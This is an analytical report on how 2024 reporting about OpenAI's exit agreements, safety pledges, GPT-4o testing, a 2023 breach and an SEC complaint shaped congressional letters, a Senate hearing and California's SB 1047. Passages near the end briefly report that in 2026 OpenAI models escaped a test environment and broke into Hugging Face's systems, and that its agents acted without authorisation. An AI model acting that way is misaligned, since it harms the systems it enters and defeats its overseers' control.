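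It is less clear how much the second story added to the first. After the first, Altman apologised and invited people to contact him. OpenAI offered the general release, in a statement to Vox, only when Vox came back with the signed documents. That suggests the documents prompted the release, but staff had also had five days to complain by then. Separating the effect of the documents from that of any complaints would require OpenAI's internal messages.

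### Have the terms come back?

Former employees have since criticised OpenAI openly. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit agreements. Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor, and no court had ruled on his allegation. Under the old terms, a signatory could have lost their equity for making such a statement.

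In a later case, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Equity at Anthropic starts to vest after six months, so he lost what anyone leaving that early would have lost, though the headline on Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was that he had given up his equity to leave. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His willingness to speak out while he held it suggests that he did not expect OpenAI to punish him, but this is weak evidence without knowing what he signed when he left that company.

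There is no public sign that OpenAI has brought the old terms back. It would find it hard to withdraw the release from people who have already relied on it, though it could change new exit agreements at any time. OpenAI has published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, but outsiders would probably learn of a change to the exit agreements only if a departing employee refused to sign them or leaked them.

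## What did the letters from Congress in 2024 obtain?

Eight members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters between July 22 and August 8, 2024. OpenAI answered the first within nine days. It repeated its promises to former staff, said it was negotiating to give a US government institute early access to its next model, and avoided a direct question about tender offers. The letters had little traceable effect, mainly because OpenAI had already done or begun most of what it described. At a Senate hearing in September, former insiders repeated some of the press's claims under oath and added new ones, but there is no sign that the hearing led to an investigation of the company.

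### Which stories the letters used

The footnotes of the three letters are the clearest documentary link between the reporting and anything officials did.

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, wrote the first letter with Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King. Five of its twelve questions have a footnote to a news story. The senators cited Fortune when they asked about OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety, and leaked documents reported by Vox when they asked about non-disparagement agreements. They cited the New York Times story about the hacker when they asked how OpenAI would keep foreign adversaries from stealing a model. Their question about independent testing before release cited the Washington Post's story about GPT-4o, and their question about testing by the US government cited a Politico article about Britain's AI Safety Institute.

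OpenAI's code of conduct, published on its website, required suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. One of the senators' questions was whether the company followed that rule itself.

Grassley (2024) relied mainly on two Washington Post stories, about GPT-4o's testing and the complaint to the SEC, and on a letter the whistleblowers had sent to the agency. He had been criticising restrictive confidentiality agreements for over a decade, with footnotes going back to a statement from 2014, and the Post's reporting gave him a new target. His staff first asked OpenAI for records on July 19, six days after the second story, and again on July 29, before he wrote on August 1.

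He asked for copies of any revised agreements and details of every SEC investigation of OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how often employees had requested the company's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts required such permission, so a record of even one request would have supported their claim.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, drew on the widest range of reporting. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2024), has 40 footnotes, eight of which cite the New York Times story of June 4. Several others cite a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's private investments, which the Journal valued at $2.8 billion or more. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from RainAI, a start-up in which Altman had invested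 over $1 million. Warren and Trahan therefore asked for OpenAI's policy on conflicts of interest and a list of any investigations into Altman's conflicts of interest.

Warren and Trahan's staff seem to have relied more on press reports than on the underlying documents. Their letter says the "Right to Warn" signatories stated that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words are not in the open letter, and the footnote cites the Times story. Warren and Trahan also wrote that the open letter was published "last month", when it was two months old. These errors do not affect the questions they asked, but they show how much the reporting shaped what Congress believed had happened.

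In a small result of the June story, Microsoft reversed its denial of the India test after Kokotajlo's account and questions from the press, according to Warren and Trahan's letter. The reversal makes Kokotajlo's claim about the test, which had looked like his word against Microsoft's, one of the better supported claims of that summer.

The letters then became news themselves. The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) connected Schatz's letter to employee warnings the newspaper had reported earlier that month. The Post also obtained Grassley's letter exclusively, and Warren and Trahan gave theirs to The Verge, which published *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). The Northwestern researchers had found similar cooperation between reporters and officials in the 1980s. Cooperating made sense for the members of Congress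 because publicity was the main pressure they could apply.

### OpenAI's reply to the five senators

Jason Kwon, who had also signed OpenAI's exit letter, replied on July 31, almost two weeks before the senators' deadline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* and The Washington Post reported parts of the reply, and Warren and Trahan quoted from it a week later. The reply compares with the senators' questions on staff, computing power and testing as follows.

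| What the senators asked | What OpenAI replied | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Will it honour its pledge to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research? | It upholds the pledge, which runs over several years and covers safety work across the company. | In part |
| Will it refrain from enforcing non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where both sides promised not to criticise each other. | Yes |
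| Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It has never cancelled anyone's vested equity and will not do so. | No |
| Can staff raise concerns safely, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | It has an anonymous hotline, and its handbook prohibits retaliation. | In part |
| Does it let independent experts test its models before release? | It consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of GPT-4o. | Yes |
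| Will it commit to letting US agencies test its next model before release? | It is "moving towards an agreement" to provide early access. | In part |

OpenAI's clearest answer was on non-disparagement, but it repeated a promise the company had made in May. Putting the promise in a signed letter to Congress would make it more embarrassing to break. OpenAI also told the senators that it had sent current and former employees a second message in July and updated its documents. That message may have been the most useful result of that month's pressure for former staff, some of whom had received unclear notices in May. But the SEC complaint became public on July 13, and Grassley's staff called on July 19. Without the exact date of the message, Schatz's letter can be given at most part of the credit.

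OpenAI was less careful when it spoke to the press. In response to Grassley, a spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees". The statement left out the exception for mutual agreements, which Bloomberg had found in the company's reply to the senators.

OpenAI said it set up the hotline, called the Integrity Line, in March 2024. If so, the hotline came two months before Vox's first story, and neither the reporting nor the letters could have prompted it. A hotline run by the company also falls short of the anonymous route to outside bodies that the "Right to Warn" signatories had requested. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone who used it had been punished.

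The figure of 100 outside experts answers the senators' question about independent testing but does little to settle the dispute over GPT-4o's single week of safety tests. It does not show how long the experts had with the model or whether anyone could have delayed the launch on their advice.

### Did the reply avoid the important questions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, wrote that OpenAI had ignored all the important questions and boasted about loosely related safety work instead. He cared most about the questions on tender offers, cybersecurity complaints from staff, and government testing.

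His criticism is strongest on tender offers. The senators evidently knew that OpenAI had threatened to shut a former employee out of future sales, since their question described that tactic. OpenAI replied only that it would not cancel vested equity, which it could have truthfully said while still excluding its critics from every sale.

It is hard to see what OpenAI gained by answering vaguely. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that it would exclude people from sales, because doing so would look terrible after Altman's public promises. OpenAI could have repeated what it told Vox in May about past sales and promised to keep the same policy. It may have wanted to be free to change the policy for later sales, but its answer gave former staff a reason to remain careful.

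OpenAI had a better reason for not answering the question about cybersecurity complaints. Its letter was likely to become public, and describing employees' complaints there could have exposed security weaknesses it might not yet have fixed. Employees who had complained in confidence might also have objected. But the senators had first asked whether there had been any complaints at all, and OpenAI could have answered yes or no and offered a private briefing on the rest.

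Stein-Perlman's complaint about government testing looks weakest in hindsight. OpenAI could hardly promise the terms of an agreement that the other side had not yet signed. By mid-September, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would share models with it before and after release.

OpenAI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute was the most substantial of the senators' requests to be met, but their letter probably did not cause it. Altman wrote on August 1 that his team "has been working with the US AI Safety Institute", and those talks probably began before July 22. Anthropic reached the same kind of agreement although none of the three letters was addressed to it. At most, the senators prompted OpenAI to disclose the talks earlier than it otherwise would have. Warren and Trahan then asked whether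 the institute could delay or stop a release, a power that would have made the agreement much more than a chance to examine models.

### The letters from Grassley and from Warren and Trahan

By August 1, OpenAI had given Grassley's staff none of the records they wanted, his spokesperson told The Washington Post. That day, an OpenAI spokesperson said publicly that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to report to any government agency, and Altman wrote on X that he wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. These statements described the company's rules, but Grassley had asked for the contracts themselves and a record of how OpenAI had applied them.

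It is unclear whether OpenAI replied to Grassley, by his deadline of August 15 or later, or to Warren and Trahan, who had asked for a reply by August 22. No reply is well known, but OpenAI may still have sent one, because companies send such replies to the member's office, which decides whether to publish them. Warner's office posted a letter about elections from Makanju (2024), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office posted one about non-consensual intimate images from Park (2024), who led OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada. OpenAI evidently answered senators at least some of the time, but a private answer to Grassley would have been of little use to former employees who wanted to know where they stood.

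Warren and Trahan's questions would have been the hardest to answer with a general assurance. They requested the messages OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July, every version of the employee handbook since January 2022, and an account of each time a product had bypassed the company's safety procedures. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed something that an employee's contract forbade. OpenAI had pointed to the handbook as protection for whistleblowers, but it would do little to protect them if the contract prevailed.

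### Why a letter compels nothing

Individual members of Congress cannot compel anyone to answer their letters, and ignoring one may annoy a politician but carries no legal penalty. The power to demand documents and testimony belongs to the House and the Senate, which exercise it mostly through committees. To compel a company, a committee must issue a subpoena under its own rules, which often require a vote or the agreement of the senior member of the other party. Someone who defies a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in jail, or sued in civil court.

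None of the three letters came with a subpoena or the threat of one. Grassley, on the Budget Committee, and Trahan, in the House, were in the minority. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee but signed only as a senator, like the other four signers.

OpenAI still had reasons to reply. Congress was considering laws that would affect it, and Schatz and his colleagues pointed out that the company was working with national security and defence agencies on cybersecurity tools. OpenAI would not want a reputation for snubbing senators, but it could avoid one by sending a polite and prompt letter, without answering every question.

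Members of Congress had the same difficulty in 2026. That August, after security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 19 House members wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson urging him to arrange hearings with the two companies' chief executives, MeriTalk reported. One of them, Greg Casar, also wrote to OpenAI and called its reply "insufficient" in a follow-up letter (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

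### The hearing of September 17, 2024

A hearing gives senators something that a letter does not, because witnesses testify under oath and senators can ask follow-up questions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses before its subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law:

- Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023;
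- William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter;
- Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist formerly at Google;
- David Evan Harris, who had worked on elections and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta.

Nobody from OpenAI's management testified, so the senators could not put Kwon's unanswered questions to the company.

The subcommittee would have been interested in AI even without that summer's stories. This was its sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, already had a draft framework for licensing AI developers and making them liable for harm. The reporting more likely affected which witnesses the subcommittee called. It had earlier heard from executives,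 including Altman, and Hawley said the subcommittee could now start to test their promises.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) is a record of the session. Toner confirmed the unapproved India test and told the senators that it had reached tens of thousands of users. She was on OpenAI's board at the time, so her testimony is good support for Kokotajlo's account. Her second example, the rushed testing of GPT-4o, adds less because OpenAI released that model after she had left, and she was describing concerns that other people had raised.

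Hawley asked Toner whether Altman had been accurate when he told the subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before release. Toner said the description could be called accurate, but that the real issue was how much testing was enough and who decided. OpenAI's written answer about 100 outside experts didn't resolve that issue either.

Saunders made the most serious new allegation. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told the subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This bore directly on the cybersecurity question that OpenAI had left open in July. He did not claim that anyone had stolen a model, and he gave no dates or technical details that an outsider could check. But he was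 a named witness testifying under oath from first-hand knowledge, which is better evidence than most of the press had been able to offer.

He also described the exit agreement to the senators. Vox's reporting may have made testimony like his easier to obtain, because the release in May reduced the financial risk for people who had signed. He did not say whether he had signed.

Blumenthal then asked about whistleblowers. Saunders wanted a designated government contact who understood the technology, and legal protection for people who report a serious risk even when no law has been broken. Mitchell said that an employee considering speaking out has nobody to ask for advice and may lose the income needed to pay a lawyer. Toner said that workers have to guess whether a safety problem is financially significant enough for the SEC's protections to apply. Blumenthal agreed that whistleblower law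 might not cover an employee who reported missing safety features, a central argument of the June open letter.

Senator Alex Padilla of California asked about the new agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Toner welcomed them but had not seen the details. She said their value would depend on what the institute could access and when, and that Congress would have to ask the institute how well the agreements were working, since much of the testing would happen in private. No one raised Warren and Trahan's question about the power to stop a release.

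Much of the rest of the session covered other subjects, such as deepfakes in elections, sexual images of children and payment for journalists. Harris told the senators that voluntary self-regulation did not work. He said that industry lobbyists in California often persuaded legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which turned a requirement into a suggestion.

Blumenthal closed the hearing without announcing an investigation, subpoena or request for documents, and no committee report or penalty against OpenAI is known to have followed. The testimony gave supporters of new legislation a sworn record to cite. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Bipartisan AI Whistleblower Bill Introduced in Congress*, Grassley introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in 2025, and its sponsors included Schatz, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn. The last three had questioned witnesses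 at the hearing.

In September 2026, two years after the hearing, Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI following reports that the company's AI agents had acted without authorisation. He quoted an employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of all such incidents by September 24 (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He added that his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits mandatory, but Congress had not passed it.

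## Which stories of 2024 were absorbed without consequence?

Four of the stories from the summer of 2024 led to no change at OpenAI that an outsider can confirm. When Fortune reported that the company had not given its Superalignment team the promised computing power, OpenAI replied that it had never promised the power to that team alone. It responded to the report about GPT-4o's rushed tests with a denial and a promise of more time for testing, but within a year journalists were reporting that testers got less. No known public change followed the report of the 2023 breach. The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is harder to classify because what the agency did with it is unknown.

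OpenAI dropped the contested terms from its exit agreements because anyone could read the leaked contracts, its own staff wanted the terms gone, and it lost almost nothing by removing them. These four cases only partly met those conditions.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mainly time on specialised chips. According to Kahn's sources, executives gave the Superalignment team of about 25 people far less than that and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

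OpenAI replied to the five senators that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". On this reading, OpenAI could be keeping its word even if Kahn's sources are right about the team.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, OpenAI dedicated the computing power to superintelligence alignment, meaning how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend, and said that many teams would contribute. But superintelligence alignment is a much narrower subject than safety. Training a chatbot to refuse to give bomb instructions is safety work, and a company that sells chatbots would pay for it anyway. OpenAI had announced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, so people naturally took the computing power to be for the team. The reply to the senators made the pledge much easier to meet.

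There was also confusion about what the 20 percent was a share of. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the computing resources it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If it had secured 100 units by then and 2,000 units by 2027, it would owe 20 units, or 1 percent of the later total. But the U.S. Senate letter asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources", and Bloomberg described the company's answer in almost the same words, which most readers would take to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI has. OpenAI's reply accurately referred to the resources it "had secured", but few readers would have noticed the difference.

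The pledge's timing was just as loose. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year. Because the four years end in July 2027, OpenAI could have spent very little on the pledge so far without breaking its literal terms.

The senators asked OpenAI to describe its steps if it was honouring the pledge, and to state the actual percentage if it was not. OpenAI said it was honouring the pledge, and so avoided having to give a figure.

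OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a similar number, but for the expanded automated monitoring of its most capable models. It estimated that this monitoring took computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that the company did not give the share of its total computing that it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of its inference, the monitoring would add only 2 percent to its total inference compute. Still, the estimate shows that OpenAI can work out how much computing power a safety measure uses and will publish the result when it chooses.

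Nobody outside OpenAI could say what would count as breaking the pledge, so the story lacked a checkable fact. Keeping the pledge would also have left OpenAI with fewer chips for training and running products. Meanwhile, the people who cared most were leaving. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The remaining staff had money at stake in the exit agreements, but not in another team's chip budget.

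### GPT-4o's week of tests

The Washington Post's sources and OpenAI agreed that the tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, took one week, but they disagreed over whether that was enough time.

According to the Post story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, was more reassuring. He said he had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed on a fallback with company leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

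This was sensible planning, and it suggests that OpenAI did not simply ignore its procedure. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass. But the fallback would help only if the testers could find and understand a problem within the week. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results internally and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to do so.

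OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it had committed to allowing more time in future, a promise that reporters could later check. A representative said that his team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but by 2025 sometimes had less than a week with a new model, and one current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI was testing "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that developers are still changing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were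 nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The number of days a test takes is a crude measure of how thorough it is. OpenAI had automated some of its procedures, and a computer can do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. But the company defended its faster testing as efficient, and did not claim to have allowed the extra time that Held had promised. The 2024 story probably did not lead to longer tests.

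OpenAI did slow down in August 2026, for reasons unrelated to the Post. It stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A month earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI then found early evidence that an unreleased model might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. The break-in gave the company far more reason to stop than its testers' complaints about a schedule had.

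In 2024 no official had the power to act on the testers' complaint. A one-week evaluation broke no law, and the voluntary commitments to the White House set no minimum length for testing. The Post's story appeared two months after GPT-4o was released, too late to delay the launch.

Lawyers have since used the Post's story in lawsuits against OpenAI. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company and Sam Altman. They alleged that Altman had brought the launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Policy Press noted that their complaint repeated the Post's detail about the launch party. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in another case, also repeats that detail and quotes the Post's anonymous source.

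The lawyers in the Lines case go further than the Post by alleging that OpenAI compressed "months of safety testing into a single week". The Post reported how long the tests took, but not that anyone had scheduled months for them. The suits also allege that GPT-4o made users emotionally dependent and in some cases contributed to suicides, but the tests the Post described were for weapons and cyberattacks. Another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a distressed teenager. The story is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI decided to launch than of what caused any death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, and said in a November 2025 filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

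The families would very probably have sued even without the Post's story, which gave their lawyers one argument among many. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over test schedules and internal messages and make its employees testify. If a case gets that far, a court could establish facts that the senators could only ask about.

### The complaint to the SEC

Unlike the other stories, the whistleblowers' June 2024 complaint to the SEC was supported by documents and went to an agency with the power to act on them. Its legal basis was the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that protects people who report to the SEC, as Legal Dive explained.

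The remedies they wanted were specific, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). They asked the SEC to:

- make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a nondisclosure clause;
- have the company tell all current and former employees about the violations, and about their right to report to the agency confidentially;
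- fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The reply did not address the most serious allegation, that staff needed the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Removing the non-disparagement terms would not by itself end such a requirement.

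The exit agreement Vox published in May supports the complaint about lost rewards. But it contained an exception for reports to government agencies, so the consent rule presumably came from other contracts, such as those employees signed when they joined.

Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation, and what happened after July 2024 is unknown. The SEC generally investigates in private and may close a case without announcing it, so it may never have opened an investigation, may have found nothing, or may still be investigating. An answer to Grassley's question about SEC investigations of OpenAI might have settled this, but none is public.

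The complaint may have helped prompt OpenAI's second message to current and former staff that July. But when OpenAI described the message to the senators, it did not mention telling staff that they could go to the SEC, the notice the whistleblowers had asked for. Kohn called the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the message that the old contracts had sent to employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

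This story should not be counted as absorbed, because perhaps nobody outside the SEC and OpenAI knows how it ended. A powerful official backed the complaint, but the public could not see whether that official used that power. The SEC may also have treated the complaint as less urgent because OpenAI had withdrawn its harshest terms in May.

### The breach of 2023

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told only the staff, at a company meeting that April. According to the New York Times story in The Star, they saw no need to go public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also thought national security was not at risk, because they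 believed the hacker was a private person with no known ties to a foreign government.

These reasons are defensible, though the second depended on OpenAI's own judgement of who the hacker was, which the FBI is better equipped to determine. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI, was not reassured and wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said that the stated grounds were that he had leaked other information, and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security warnings had led to it.

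In that denial, a spokesperson said OpenAI appreciated "the concerns Leopold raised". The company therefore had little left to keep secret when it did not answer the senators' question about such complaints later that month.

No publicly known change at OpenAI can be traced to the breach story. The company pointed to its new Safety and Security Committee, which included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. But it had created the committee and appointed Nakasone before the Times published, so the story cannot have prompted either decision.

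OpenAI responded differently to another security problem that became public the same week. One of its apps had left users' conversations unencrypted, and the company soon patched it, Fortune (2024) reported. The app's flaw affected customers, the fix was easy, and outside experts could check it. The breach, by contrast, was more than a year old, and OpenAI could not recover what the hacker had read. It could have published an account of the break-in and of what it had fixed since, but no law clearly required this. American breach-reporting laws mostly cover personal information, and the hacker had taken technical discussions.

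The Hugging Face incident of 2026 had what the 2024 stories lacked. The break-in was at another company, so OpenAI could not have disclosed it only to its own staff. OpenAI cut off risky research from the internet and publicly described the new controls. Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter that OpenAI had still not released the logs he wanted, but he had far more information than the senators had in 2024.

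### Did some of these stories work slowly?

A story that changed nothing in 2024 may still have given legislators an example to use later. The five senators cited all four of these stories in a single letter, so at least some members of Congress knew of them. But a story should be credited with a later law only if the law addresses the problem the journalists reported and there is some sign that the people who wrote or argued for the law used the story.

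The SEC complaint comes closest. Grassley cited it in his letter to OpenAI, told the Post that the company's nondisclosure agreements "must change", and introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in 2025. But he had campaigned against such agreements long before the complaint, and by 2025 he could also point to the exit agreements, the "Right to Warn" letter and sworn testimony. The complaint probably strengthened his case, but he might well have introduced the bill without it.

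This is harder to argue for the testing story. Companies had already committed to the White House in 2023 to test their models and report on the results, and SB 1047 had been introduced five months before the Post published. The story could have helped legislators defend a testing rule, but they did not get the idea from it.

The breach is an obvious argument for requiring AI companies to report security incidents, but that is not evidence that any legislator used it. A law that required companies to report only stolen models or catastrophic harm would not have covered this breach, in which a hacker read an employee forum.

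Fortune's story about computing power is the least likely to affect the law, even slowly, because the obvious legal remedy would tell companies how to divide up their chips, which is much more intrusive than requiring them to publish test results. The story could still matter without a law. When the four years run out in July 2027, OpenAI will no longer be able to say that most of the computing power is still to come, and a reporter could ask for the total.

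## What did the reporting add to SB 1047?

The reporting probably helped widen SB 1047's existing whistleblower section. Two months before Vox's first story, the bill barred AI developers from silencing or punishing employees who told California's Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 also protected employees who reported grave dangers when no law had been broken. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the wider protection never took effect.

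### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) mainly concerned companies that trained a "covered model", one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for the risk of "critical harm". Critical harm broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed, report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The Attorney General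 could sue a developer that broke these rules.

### The whistleblower section before May 2024

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised the March 20 version of SB 1047. Under that version, a developer could not stop an employee from giving information to the Attorney General, or retaliate afterwards, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was out of compliance. Developers had to tell staff who worked on covered models about these rights. The Attorney General could publish a complaint if doing so served the public interest.

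The bill's April 16 text, printed a month before Vox's story, was more detailed. It defined employees to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with a model's hazardous capabilities. It also required developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These provisions already covered most of what the "Right to Warn" signatories requested in June when they asked for an anonymous route to company boards.

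In April, the section's main additions to existing law were the internal channel and the broad definition of an employee. The legal research group LawAI pointed out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) that California's Labor Code already protected employees who reported a violation of any law to a government agency, and forbade internal policies against whistleblowing. If SB 1047 had become law, those protections would have covered employees who reported violations of its safety rules. An employee who saw a danger that no rule addressed would still have had no violation to report.

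### The June committee analysis

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) held a hearing on SB 1047 on June 18, two weeks after the "Right to Warn" letter. The staff analysis opens with three paragraphs from the letter. The staff then quoted the signatories' complaint that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, and presented the bill as a way to strengthen those obligations.

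This is unusually direct evidence that the letter had reached people working on the bill. However, the staff used the letter to argue for the whole bill, and their analysis mentions neither Vox's stories nor non-disparagement agreements. Their summary of the whistleblower rule repeats the Senate committee's April summary word for word, which suggests that the core of the protection had not yet changed.

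The analysis also lists promises that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had made about future amendments, including one to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on "expanding whistleblower protections". The staff did not explain what the expansion would include or why Wiener had agreed to it.

The committee staff gave much fuller reasons for their committee's proposed amendments. One removed an exemption for developers who certified that a model was harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers would have to certify a model before training it, and the staff agreed that this was confusing. Other amendments required outside audits from 2028 and created a board to supervise the state office that would oversee developers. The analysis doesn't connect any of these changes to the press.

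That August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the whistleblower protections because people in the industry had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. In a written statement, she argued that "employees must be able to report dangerous practices without fear of retaliation". She also wanted the protections to cover more than the known risks of AI, because these systems might cause harms that nobody could yet predict.

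The bill had contained some whistleblower protections since at least March, so she helped expand them rather than introduce them. But her explanation is the best evidence that the reporting affected the text. Vox had made the punitive agreements public in May, and by June Wiener had promised her committee that he would do more for whistleblowers.

### What changed in the text

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on July 2, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists a new version printed the next day. The expansion probably entered the bill in that version, because it was the only one the legislature printed between the privacy committee's amendments of June 20 and The Markup's August 12 story describing the expansion.

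The early and final versions compare as follows.

| | March and April 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the section cover? | Employees. By April 16, also corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with hazardous capabilities. | The same groups, plus subcontractors who dealt with the risk of critical harm. |
| What may they report? | That the developer is breaking the bill's safety rules. | The same, or that an AI model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer has broken no law. |
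| To whom? | The Attorney General. By April 16, also an anonymous internal channel. | The Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the internal channel. |
| Does it bar contracts that prevent disclosure? | Not expressly, though a developer may not prevent a report to the Attorney General. | Yes, if an employer uses or enforces terms of employment to prevent a report to either official. |

The most important change widened what people could report. The early versions protected reports that a developer had broken rules about covered models, but no covered model was known to exist. The privacy committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. The final text also protected employees who reported a danger from a smaller model, as long as their employer had trained a covered one.

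Daniel Kokotajlo probably overstated what SB 1047 would have done in the best-known example, the unapproved India test. He told reporters that if the bill had been in effect in 2022, it would have prevented the test or led an employee to report it promptly. OpenAI had almost certainly not trained a covered model by then, so the section would not have applied to the company. Even if it had applied, an employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that an early version of GPT-4 posed a risk of mass casualties or something comparable. The committee's staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause such harm.

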